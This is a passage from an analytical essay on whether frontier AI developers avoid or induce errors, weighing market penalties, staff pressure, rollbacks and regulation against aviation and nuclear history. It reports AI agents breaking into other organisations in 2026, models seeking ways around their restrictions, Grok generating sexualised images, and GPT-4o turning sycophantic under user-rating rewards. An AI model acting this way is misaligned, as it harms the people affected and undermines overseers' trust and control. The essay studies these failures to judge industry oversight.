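Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalised deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, and take this as a sign that the problem is common to organisations in general. But if even well-run airlines have it, finding it at an AI company does not show that the company belongs with shipping rather than aviation. To judge that, one would need to know how far the company's practices have drifted and whether anyone outside it is strong enough to reverse the drift.

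The evidence about AI companies is thin. Barkett and colleagues cite four works for the claim that people arguing for caution now carry the burden of proof, but three of them date from 2018 or earlier, before the present industry existed. None of their evidence shows a particular developer shortening a particular check and then treating the shorter version as standard. "Erosion" is also an odd word to use when the industry never had much oversight. The British and American testing bodies are new, so outside scrutiny may be growing, even if more slowly than the models' capabilities. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers employ many more people who worry openly about catastrophe than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They reply that awareness does not help much while the incentives stay the same, but admit that this is hard to verify.

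Barkett and colleagues propose a test but have not run it. Researchers could compare successive versions of each company's safety framework with a calendar of rival launches, incidents and new findings. The rules should change when safety information arrives if the companies are learning, and loosen when competitors gain ground if deviance is becoming normal. In a year as crowded as 2026, a rival's launch and a new safety finding may come in the same week, making it hard to tell which prompted a change. The test would still provide better evidence than more parallels with Challenger. For now, the analogy gives good reasons to look for drift at AI companies but does not establish that it has happened.

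### Self-policing and good operations

Two other critics doubt that the companies' proposed remedies would work. The first is Dave Karpf, who has long analysed the manifestos of technology executives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf argues that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, whereas evaluators inside an AI company depend on its goodwill. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. Karpf expects the relationship between evaluators and AI companies to resemble the one between Arthur Andersen and Enron, the energy company it audited, which collapsed in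 2001 after an accounting fraud.

The comparison weakens the optimists' case, because Arthur Andersen had a famous name to protect and lost it. But American law already required Enron to have its accounts audited, so the example suggests that a legal requirement is not enough either if the company chooses and pays its own examiner. Karpf also says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. That no longer describes Amodei's position, if it ever did. In the November essay he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

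The other critic, Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes that sentence with approval in his newsletter, thezvi. He argues against what he calls the operational excellence theory, the belief that good work and moderate caution can make the risks of AI acceptable. Amodei comes close to it when he writes that the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz concedes that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. He doubts that they will be enough for systems far more capable than people, because he thinks nobody yet knows how to give such systems the goals their makers intend. Airline procedures work because engineers understand why wings fail. If Mowshowitz is right, a developer could meet all of Perrow's conditions and still lose control of a model. His argument is about future systems, so the companies' conduct in 2026 can do little to confirm or refute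 it.

His criticism of present practice is easier to check. He writes that all the major developers test their models and use outside testers, but that nothing guarantees the tests have "teeth", and that a company determined to game its risk reports could do so. He also says that embedded evaluators have not received the full employee-like access they were promised, because developers want to protect their trade secrets.

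Some insiders agree with part of this. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in the autumn of 2026. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or preventing nuclear meltdowns. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* collects the reactions. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, said he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He complained that companies release models with flaws they already know about, which speeds up shipping without speeding up learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" answered that the policy had been a massive success. He argued that if models have now become too dangerous to scale much further, people learned this through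 iterative deployment.

Both could be right, because a release can reveal unknown faults while known ones go unrepaired. Their real disagreement is over who must prove what before the next step. Barkett and colleagues want developers to produce positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release, and want the power to stop it held by people who do not also decide when to ship. In response to Robinson, OpenAI said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*.

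### Errors that customers notice and errors that they do not

Perhaps the optimists and the critics are describing different errors. An intermediate view is that frontier AI avoids errors that are frequent, visible and reversible, and induces errors that are rare, hidden or irreversible. This view is also a reconstruction, though several people hold something close to it.

If a coding assistant often calls functions that do not exist, thousands of users notice within a day, some switch to a competitor, and the developer can correct the fault before it does much harm. Fixing it is commercially worthwhile. If a model looks for a way around its restrictions once in several million tasks, most customers will never see it happen. An engineer who spends six months preventing it has no visible result, and a manager with a launch to meet will be tempted to move that engineer to the coding assistant.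 On this view, that transfer makes the industry error-inducing for rare faults. Without it, the industry would only be what Perrow called error-neutral about them.

An error can also be frequent and stay hidden. Kroll and colleagues describe a program, much simpler than a frontier model, that helped decide which American patients should get extra care. It used healthcare costs to measure how ill patients were. Black patients spend far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the program consistently underestimated their needs. No single patient could have seen this from their own case.

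When an error is irreversible, the developer learns too late to help the people harmed. Robinson is the clearest example of someone near the intermediate view. In Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026), he describes OpenAI's approach as fixing problems once they emerge, and says that an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any single reactor meltdown. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei wrote in his September essay that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth within six to 12 months. Andrew Maynard divides risks differently in Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*. He finds the companies surprisingly diligent about mapping some risks, but says others are "orphans" that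 nobody takes responsibility for.

The best objection to the intermediate view is that rare disasters may have small, visible forerunners. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology that builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier paper, points out that misbehaving agents became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. Developers may therefore be able to learn about the worst errors from minor ones. But the same essay concedes that its framework overestimated how reliably companies would take basic precautions, and gave too little attention to what can go wrong while developers are still building and testing a model. Customers cannot punish a fault at that stage because they do not have the product yet, so warnings may well come when the market gives companies the least reason to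 act on them.

The intermediate view also supports the optimists' case less than it appears to, because almost any consumer industry fixes faults that annoy its customers every day. Airlines earned Perrow's label by dealing with errors that are rare and, for the people on board, irreversible. They used confidential near-miss reports and independent investigators to do this.

### Whether only law can do it

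Whether the industry can become error-avoiding without legislation is a separate question. Someone who holds the intermediate view might expect insurers, large customers or auditors to give companies the incentives they lack, while someone else might think that AI companies already behave fairly well but that only a law will keep them that way.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, is close to the law-only position. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) quotes her as doubting that anyone will address the coming risks without "really robust interventions" that change what companies have reason to test and fix. Karpf's argument about bank supervisors also supports that position. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei now agrees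 that voluntary measures are too fragile, since one company's retreat from its commitments would be enough to endanger the public. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar of Texas answered Amodei's essay with "Laws are better". But Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, which would close part of the industry rather than make it better at avoiding errors.

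Under a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Mother Jones objects that this leaves out a great deal of harm. On the intermediate view, a high threshold makes some sense because customers and courts can deal with many smaller errors. The requirement that the risk be foreseeable and imminent is more worrying, because hidden errors are hard to foresee.

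Aviation's history gives the law-only view qualified support. Law was probably necessary there, but as the 737 MAX showed, it was not sufficient.

### Where the views part

The three views of today's industry lead to different expectations on six points. Most of the entries below are inferences from the arguments, since few of the people involved have made explicit predictions.

| Disputed point | If the industry avoids errors | If it induces them | If it depends on the error |
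|---|---|---|---|
| Market penalties | Careless developers lose more customers, staff or investors than they gained by hurrying | Losses are small and brief, and the fastest developers keep growing | Customers punish faults they meet themselves, but not break-ins at other organisations |
| Fast repair | Fixes come before much harm and carry over to the next model | Easy repair becomes an excuse for releasing early, and old faults return | Repair works for faults that users can see and undo, and comes too late for the rest |
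| Outside tests | Bad findings delay, restrict or stop releases | Companies publish the findings and release the model anyway | Findings count for dangers that testers can measure, and for little elsewhere |
| Launch dates | Companies wait, even with a rival about to launch | The date stays fixed and the tests shrink to fit | Companies wait after an alarming result, but not because of an unexplained doubt |
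| Written commitments | Rules change when safety information changes | Rules loosen when competitors gain ground | Cheap, specific rules last, and rules that could halt development weaken |
| Serious incidents | Companies disclose early, let outsiders investigate and learn from one another's failures | Companies disclose late, investigate themselves and find a narrow cause | Public incidents bring large changes, and private near misses bring few |

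Some of these results will be ambiguous. If a developer pauses training after its agents break into another company, an optimist can cite the pause as evidence that the industry corrects itself, and a critic can cite the break-in as evidence that earlier checks failed. Critics also should not count every omitted check as drift and every completed one as symbolic, since nothing a company did could then count in its favour. The order of events will often help in interpreting a result. A developer that holds back a model before anyone outside knows of the fault has acted on its own information. If it does so only after a journalist has called, it has responded to outside pressure, which may be absent when the next fault occurs.

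## Whether the market punishes unsafe developers

The optimists' first premise was that a handful of conspicuous companies have too much to lose to be careless. Whether that fear changes a decision is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a developer can launch a model a month early by skipping a check. If it cares only about its own profits, it will keep the check only when

added chance of a failure × chance that the failure becomes public and people trace it to the developer × the developer's loss > the gain from launching early.

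This calculation includes harm to other people only if the developer loses customers, staff or investors because of it, or has to pay damages. In the table below, which uses illustrative figures rather than estimates, launching a month early is worth $150 million.

| Kind of failure | Added chance of failure | Chance that it is public and traced | Developer's loss | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
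| A fault that users soon notice | 30% | 90% | $1 billion | $270 million |
| A fault that outsiders rarely detect | 30% | 10% | $1 billion | $30 million |
| A rare disaster | 0.1% | 90% | $100 billion | $90 million |

Only the fault that users notice has a high enough expected cost to make the developer wait, even though the disaster would cost the developer a hundred times as much. The disaster's $100 billion cost may be everything the company has. If so, the expected penalty would still be $90 million even for a disaster that did $1 trillion of damage.

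Market pressure also depends on who gets hurt. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) distinguishes accidents that harm a company's customers from accidents that harm third parties. Customers who expect a product to hurt them pay less for it or go elsewhere, which gives the company some of the incentive for safety that the law would otherwise have to provide. Third parties can't apply this pressure because they don't buy the product. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, so he has an interest in finding gaps that insurance could fill, but this part of his argument is standard economics.

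### Blame that the whole industry shares

These figures hold only if people blame the right company. Suppose instead that after a visible failure people decide AI products in general are unsafe, and five companies of equal size share the $1 billion loss equally. The careless developer now loses $200 million, and its expected penalty falls from $270 million to $54 million, so it will skip the check. The other four lose $800 million between them, however careful they were.

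Trout expects something like this in frontier AI, because customers can judge an industry's reputation more easily than the safety of one product. In the economic models he reviews, reputation also becomes a weaker check when there are more competitors or their products are more alike. Frontier AI has few competitors, which supports the optimists' case, but their products are close substitutes.

According to KTVU's chronology, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged between 21 July and 18 September 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations. This made it hard for even an attentive customer to single out one of the four and punish it by switching to another.

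Shared blame can also make companies police one another. After Three Mile Island, the owners of American nuclear plants realised they were "hostages of each other" and set up an institute to inspect plants, collect good practices and issue report cards. Their mutual insurer later used the institute's inspections to help set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But the owners acted after the accident, and a federal regulator could revoke their licences.

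Earlier, when the owner of the Three Mile Island plant sued the manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did. Perrow's third condition is information on errors, and fear for the industry's reputation had reduced it. AI companies also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it has a very long way to go before it resembles the nuclear institute.

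### Share prices after AI failures

Economists usually look for reputational penalties with an *event study*. They estimate how a company's share price would have moved on a given day without the event, and subtract this from the actual movement. If a share that normally follows the market falls 2 per cent on a day when the market rises 1 per cent, its *abnormal return* is minus 3 per cent.

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) applied the method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell, and fell further in more recent years, as the optimists would predict. But small companies suffered more than large ones, and inaccurate results lowered share prices more than safety failures did. Privacy and fairness failures had an even smaller effect. Investors apparently react most to faults that customers encounter themselves, and least at companies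 the size of Google or Meta.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger average cumulative loss of 21.04 per cent after AI incidents, while the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13 per cent over three days. However, the average covers only five companies, so a large loss at one of them for unrelated reasons could account for much of it.

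Research on cyberattacks shows how fragile such results can be. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, a 2024 event study of attacks on listed companies, at first found losses that were significant at the 1 per cent level. After the researchers corrected their standard errors, the average loss was no longer statistically significant, although data breaches and attacks on healthcare companies still stood out as harmful.

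AI news is especially hard to study this way because it also moves competitors' shares. The consultancy Brattle discusses the problem in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026). If a careless developer's shares fall by 5 per cent and an index of AI companies falls by 4 per cent on the same news, a study that uses the index as its benchmark may report a loss of only 1 per cent. The other 4 per cent is also a real loss, but careful companies suffer it too.

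Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by kind of AI risk and tested whether shares more sensitive to each kind earned higher returns as compensation. Only news in the misinformation category had a reliable effect, about half a percentage point a month. Its peaks mostly coincided with news about policy, such as the EU's AI Act, so investors may have been responding to the prospect of clearer rules. Coverage of system failures did not yield a usable measure. Investors may still respond to such failures without requiring a higher return, because they can spread the risk of one company's mistakes across many shares. The articles also predate the break-ins of 2026.

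### Who gets the blame

Public failures often damage reputations, whatever their effect on share prices. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of documented failures of chatbots and similar applications, found that almost 90 per cent damaged the reputation of the organisation running the system. The consequences were severe in about a fifth of these cases, and often the organisation took the system offline. Almost 90 per cent is far too high an estimate of the chance that a failure becomes public, because reviewers can only count documented failures.

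The organisation that suffers is also often not the one that built the model. *RealHarm*'s severe cases include a parcel company and a Chevrolet dealership whose chatbots misbehaved. According to *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), Air Canada owed a refund of US$482, plus its legal costs, after a Canadian tribunal held it responsible for false information from its chatbot. Researchers who study incidents now routinely distinguish the *provider* of an AI system from its *deployer*. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which assembled 9,001 incidents recorded since 2016 to compare with companies' own disclosures, makes this distinction. A developer that sells through other businesses may therefore avoid some of the bad publicity, though an aggrieved business customer can do it more harm than press coverage.

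Alphabet, Google's parent company, is the usual example of a developer that the market did punish. In February 2023, Google published a demonstration of its new chatbot, Bard, which wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value. The loss was so large for a small mistake because investors were already worried that Google was falling behind, and the error seemed to confirm it. Only the day before, Microsoft had presented a new version of its Bing search engine, built with OpenAI's technology. Alphabet's shares recovered within months. If anything, Google's managers learned that investors would punish them for being late, and the most obvious response is to launch sooner.

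### Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has the clearest record of repeated, public and easily traced failures. Its chatbot, Grok, answers users on Musk's social network X. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions, published the instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring. In July, after another change, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, released its next model, Grok 4, a day later, and apologised at the end of the week.

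Within a week of the Hitler posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same ceiling. The scandal did not lead officials to drop xAI, but they had presumably chosen the companies before July, so the contract is poor evidence that they did not care about the posts.

A worse scandal followed at the turn of the year. Users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Meanwhile, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than it had sought. In February SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. Grok's share of the American chatbot market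 rose between December and January, according to estimates from the research firm Apptopia reported by Reuters.

None of this is a clean test. Investors had probably agreed to the funding before the worst of the publicity, and a price that Musk's companies set between themselves is not a market price. Grok might also have gained more users without the scandal. Still, if reputation disciplines AI developers, a visible loss should be most likely in a case like this, and it is hard to find one.

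Governments had more effect. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, regulators in Britain and the European Union opened formal investigations, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Publicity deserves some credit because it helped prompt the governments to act.

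Customers may have done so little because they were not the victims. Ian Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, concludes in a chapter on airlines that profit-maximising companies should offer different levels of safety, since some customers will pay more for it than others. Musk has marketed Grok as less restricted than its competitors, and some people evidently want that. Such a market might be tolerable if the buyers took the risk themselves, but the women in the pictures had not chosen Grok.

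### Anthropic on the stock market

OpenAI was not publicly traded when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so there was no share price from which to measure the market's reaction. Revenue is an imprecise measure because the market is growing quickly. A company that would have grown by 60 per cent, but grows by 50 because of a scandal, has lost a good deal of business and will still report record revenue.

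Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. On 19 November it completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion. The break-ins therefore did not stop it from raising money on the stock market, though nobody can say what its shares would have sold for without them. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first company devoted purely to AI to list its shares, so investors had no close comparison for valuing it.

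On 30 November Amodei published the essay announcing that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. The shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, to $106.45, WPXI reported. An optimist might conclude that investors reward caution, but at least four other things could explain the rise:

- MSCI, which compiles widely used share indexes, was adding Anthropic at the close of trading that day, so funds that track the indexes had to buy.
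- The shares had already risen about 11 per cent the previous Friday and were up again before Monday's opening, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).
- Several brokers had begun to cover the company with recommendations to buy, as CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) noted.
- The delay was not entirely news. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month.

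The price was also volatile. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) gives a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a high of $123.20 on 3 December, a rise of two-thirds in eight days. With swings that large, nobody can attribute a particular part of one day's gain to one essay. Index purchases do not guarantee a rise either. SpaceX fell by nearly 7 per cent on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100.

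The reaction counts weakly against one of the critics' claims. If investors wanted speed above all else, a publicised delay should have hurt the shares, and there is no sign that it did. Amodei called the company's delays in launching models "costly", according to Scripps News. Perhaps investors thought a more careful Anthropic would be worth more in the long run. Tech Trenches offers a less flattering explanation, that the money-making products had arrived on schedule and outsiders could not verify the delay. Either way, one day's trading in a company that had been public for 11 days is very little evidence.

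### Whether markets disciplined the airlines

If pressure from frightened shareholders and passengers made Perrow's model industry safe, optimists could reasonably hope for the same in AI. Economists have tested this explanation of the industry's safety, and their results mostly don't support it.

In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) noted that airlines can insure against most of the direct costs of a crash but not against losing passengers. They compared how many people flew with an airline after a crash with an estimate of how many would have flown otherwise. They found that crashes had little or no effect on demand before 1978, when the US government began to let airlines choose their own routes and fares, and weak evidence that later crashes reduced it. The airlines' share prices fell by a statistically significant amount, but the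 loss was quite small relative to the accident's total cost to society.

Airline crashes are a favourable case for the deterrence condition. Almost everyone hears of a crash and knows whose aircraft it was, so the chance of publicity and tracing is close to one. The penalty was still small because the airlines lost little. For the market to deter unsafe AI development, customers would have to react more strongly than airline passengers did, or developers would have to gain less by hurrying.

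Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found larger movements in share prices after accidents, but attributed them to short-term trading and concluded that they gave airlines no direct motive to improve. Savage observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, even though it is arguably the most important quality of a flight. An airline that advertised fewer crashes than its competitors would remind its own passengers of the risk of crashing.

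Boeing is a partial exception, since it lost many billions of dollars after the two 737 MAX crashes. Much of that loss came from regulators grounding the aircraft, which stopped deliveries. Without the groundings, airlines that had waited years for the aircraft might well have kept flying it, as they did after the first crash.

Airlines thus became very safe without strong punishment from passengers or investors. This counts against the premise that reputation makes an industry avoid errors. But it also suggests that an industry such as AI can become safe without strong market punishment if it has the reporting systems, investigators and regulators that aviation has.

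### Deterrence before an incident

Defenders of reputation have a good reply to all these studies. Event studies examine companies that had a failure, so they miss the companies on which reputation works best. If a developer spends an extra month on tests because it fears a scandal, and the scandal never happens, there is no event to study.

A small reaction to a crash may even be consistent with strong incentives. Passengers who believe that every airline meets the same high standard can reasonably treat a crash as bad luck that does little to predict the next flight. Investors who already consider a developer careless will likewise have marked down its shares, and a new failure will not surprise them much.

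This reply can explain almost any result, so testing it requires looking for signs of fear before an incident. One sign would be a price premium for safety, since customers who punish carelessness should also pay more for care. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that they do not, because a company that pays for safety teams and red-teaming cannot charge more for its products. Investors say they value responsible AI but cannot tell who practises it. The paper argues for independent certification, so it has reason to stress the problem. It also cites surveys in which companies that invest in responsible AI adopt the technology faster, but this commercial benefit goes more to the users of AI than to its developers.

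The other trace is in what companies do when a safety concern conflicts with a launch date. Fear of a scandal can hold back a launch only if managers expect the scandal to hurt their company, and they base that expectation on what has happened to others. xAI's record would not frighten them much, but Three Mile Island might, because that accident hurt American nuclear companies for decades. Frontier developers may fear a single enormous accident much more than ordinary embarrassment. But as the arithmetic at the start of the section shows, that fear would have little effect on a company that weighs expected losses if the accident seems unlikely enough, and people who found AI companies may be inclined to think it unlikely.

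### Staff

Employees can act before an accident, and they know things that customers and investors do not. A researcher who resigns publicly also raises the middle term of the deterrence condition, because it is harder for a developer to hide a fault that its employees are willing to discuss.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling more capable future systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks. His move fits Amodei's account of the race to the top, which predicts that careless developers will lose researchers to competitors with better reputations for safety. But OpenAI disbanded the team Leike had led, and David Robinson made a similar complaint when he left more than two years later. The departures may have hurt the company without changing its practices, and they removed people who would have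 argued for caution inside it.

Staff can press their employers without resigning, as they did with the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. Amodei gave his essay that September almost the same title, though this does not show that the letter persuaded him. Signing a letter commits staff to much less than striking or resigning does, and a company that expects everyone to stay can thank them for their views without acting on them.

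The most effective staff revolt in the industry's history defended a chief executive against the board that oversaw him. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him, and he was back within five days. Many employees admired Altman and thought the board had behaved badly. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of employees' shares, which the crisis had put in doubt.

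The main weakness of staff as a substitute for Perrow's unions is that they can hold much of their wealth in company shares, which gain value when a launch goes ahead on time. An airline pilot who refuses to fly doesn't have that much at stake in an on-time departure. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the demand after journalists reported it. Employees at a frontier company can still say no to a launch, but they may give up a fortune by doing so, and they have no union to back them and usually no regulator to call.

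## Whether fast patching and rollback prevent harm

If customers and investors seldom punish a fault severely, preventing harm depends largely on how quickly developers repair it. A developer that hosts its own model can often fix a fault for all users within a day or so, which no shipowner or aircraft manufacturer can do. But users are exposed to the fault until somebody notices it, and the earlier version the developer restores may have faults of its own.

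### How developers change a hosted model

A hosted model runs on servers belonging to the developer or to a cloud company such as Amazon. The user's phone or laptop only sends text and displays the reply, so a change on the servers applies to the next question that anyone asks. Developers have four main ways to make a change:

- The *system prompt* is a set of written instructions that the model receives before every conversation. A developer can edit it in minutes and apply the change to all users within hours. The edit leaves the model's training as it was, so it may work only some of the time. As xAI found with Grok, a new instruction can also cause a fault.
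- A *filter* is a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers. Making an existing filter stricter is about as quick as editing the system prompt, but building one for a new kind of fault takes longer. Stricter filters also block more harmless requests.
- The *weights* are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers. In a full rollback, the developer loads the previous weights onto every server. OpenAI took about 24 hours to do this for ChatGPT in April 2025.
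- Retraining can remove a fault while keeping the new version's improvements, but it usually takes weeks or months.

Developers can also limit the damage in advance with a *staged rollout*, in which a small share of users get a new version first and the rest get it only if nothing goes wrong. In an *A/B test*, some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and the developer compares how the two groups rate the answers and how often they return.

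Grounding an aircraft fleet is far more expensive than rolling back an AI model. After the 20-month grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, airlines still had to update each aircraft and train its pilots. If a one-day rollback had been available, the FAA would have had little reason to let the fleet keep flying after the first crash. But grounding has the advantage that a parked aircraft can't crash. After a rollback, people keep using the product, so their safety depends on the older version.

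### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The update made it *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's post-mortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

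The fault came from the last stage of training, called reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave the model more recent data.

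Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for illustration, that a candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If ratings count for a fifth of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5, and training will push the model towards flattery. This kind of interaction between changes that each look harmless resembles what Perrow calls a system accident.

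But OpenAI did have warnings from some of its expert testers, who talk to each model at length before a launch. They said that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. The *offline tests*, which run a model on prepared questions without involving users, generally looked good, though none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users in the A/B test also liked the new version. OpenAI's managers chose to rely on these measurements over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

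*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not "explicitly flagged" sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss the problem. Four said that users in the A/B test had been more likely to return daily, which mattered a great deal to the product's managers. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so labs could already test for the problem.

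Once the update was public, users complained right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a soggy cereal café was a good business idea and learned that it had potential. OpenAI reacted quickly:

- On Thursday 24 April it began the rollout, and on Friday it completed it.
- By Sunday 27 April it had concluded from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
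- On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- On Friday 2 May it published the longer post-mortem.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said little about the tests. Simon Willison, a software developer, called it "relatively thin". In Willison (2025), *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, he compared the longer account to a good post-mortem of a computer outage. That account includes a decision that made OpenAI look bad, and other developers could learn from it.

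OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Although these are only promises, an error-avoiding company would make much the same ones.

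### The version that OpenAI restored

The rollback removed the worst of the sycophancy but left a milder form in place for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's two post-mortems described the restored version as more balanced, but it dated from late March, and Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

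The journalists found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases suggest that the milder, longer-lasting fault was at least as serious as the one that OpenAI removed in five days. They do not measure the harm done by the April update, because they span months and several versions, and the chatbot did not necessarily cause every crisis.

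In August OpenAI made GPT-5, which was less likely to agree with delusions, the default model. It had planned to retire GPT-4o at the same time, but kept it for paying subscribers after users protested. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1 per cent of customers were using it, but that was still about 800,000 people, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*. Products that other companies had built on GPT-4o could continue to use it, according to Telecinco's *ChatGPT apaga, definitivamente, su modelo de lenguaje más polémico* (2026).

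OpenAI could have withdrawn GPT-4o within a day at any time, but many of its users did not want it to. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model* (Schechner, 2026) reports that one of them cried on hearing that the model would be withdrawn. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and shared a goal of raising daily use by 5 per cent before the end of the year. Customers penalised OpenAI for the April update because the flattery was absurd. But flattery that users enjoy brings them back, so customers may reward a developer for leaving it in.

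Later models do seem less sycophantic. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 gave over two-thirds fewer sycophantic answers than earlier versions. It also mentions outside research that found improvements in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some users say ChatGPT flatters them as much as ever, but a reporter's five informal tests for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* did not support this. So OpenAI appears to have reduced sycophancy through retraining that took months, and the rollback only gave it time to do so.

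### Estimating exposure

A rough estimate of how often users meet a fault is

users per day × failure rate × days until the developer has detected and repaired it.

OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. We assume that 200 million used it on a given day. Nobody has published how many of them received an answer that encouraged something harmful, so we use one in 1,000 only for illustration. Friday, Saturday and Sunday count as three full days of exposure. If the edited system prompt and the gradual rollback halved the rate on Monday and Tuesday, those two days add the equivalent of one more.

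| Scenario | Users per day | Failure rate | Days | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The April update as OpenAI handled it | 200 million | 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 800,000 |
| The same update with no rollback and a month's wait for a repair | 200 million | 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 6 million |
| The same update given to 1 per cent of users | 2 million | 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
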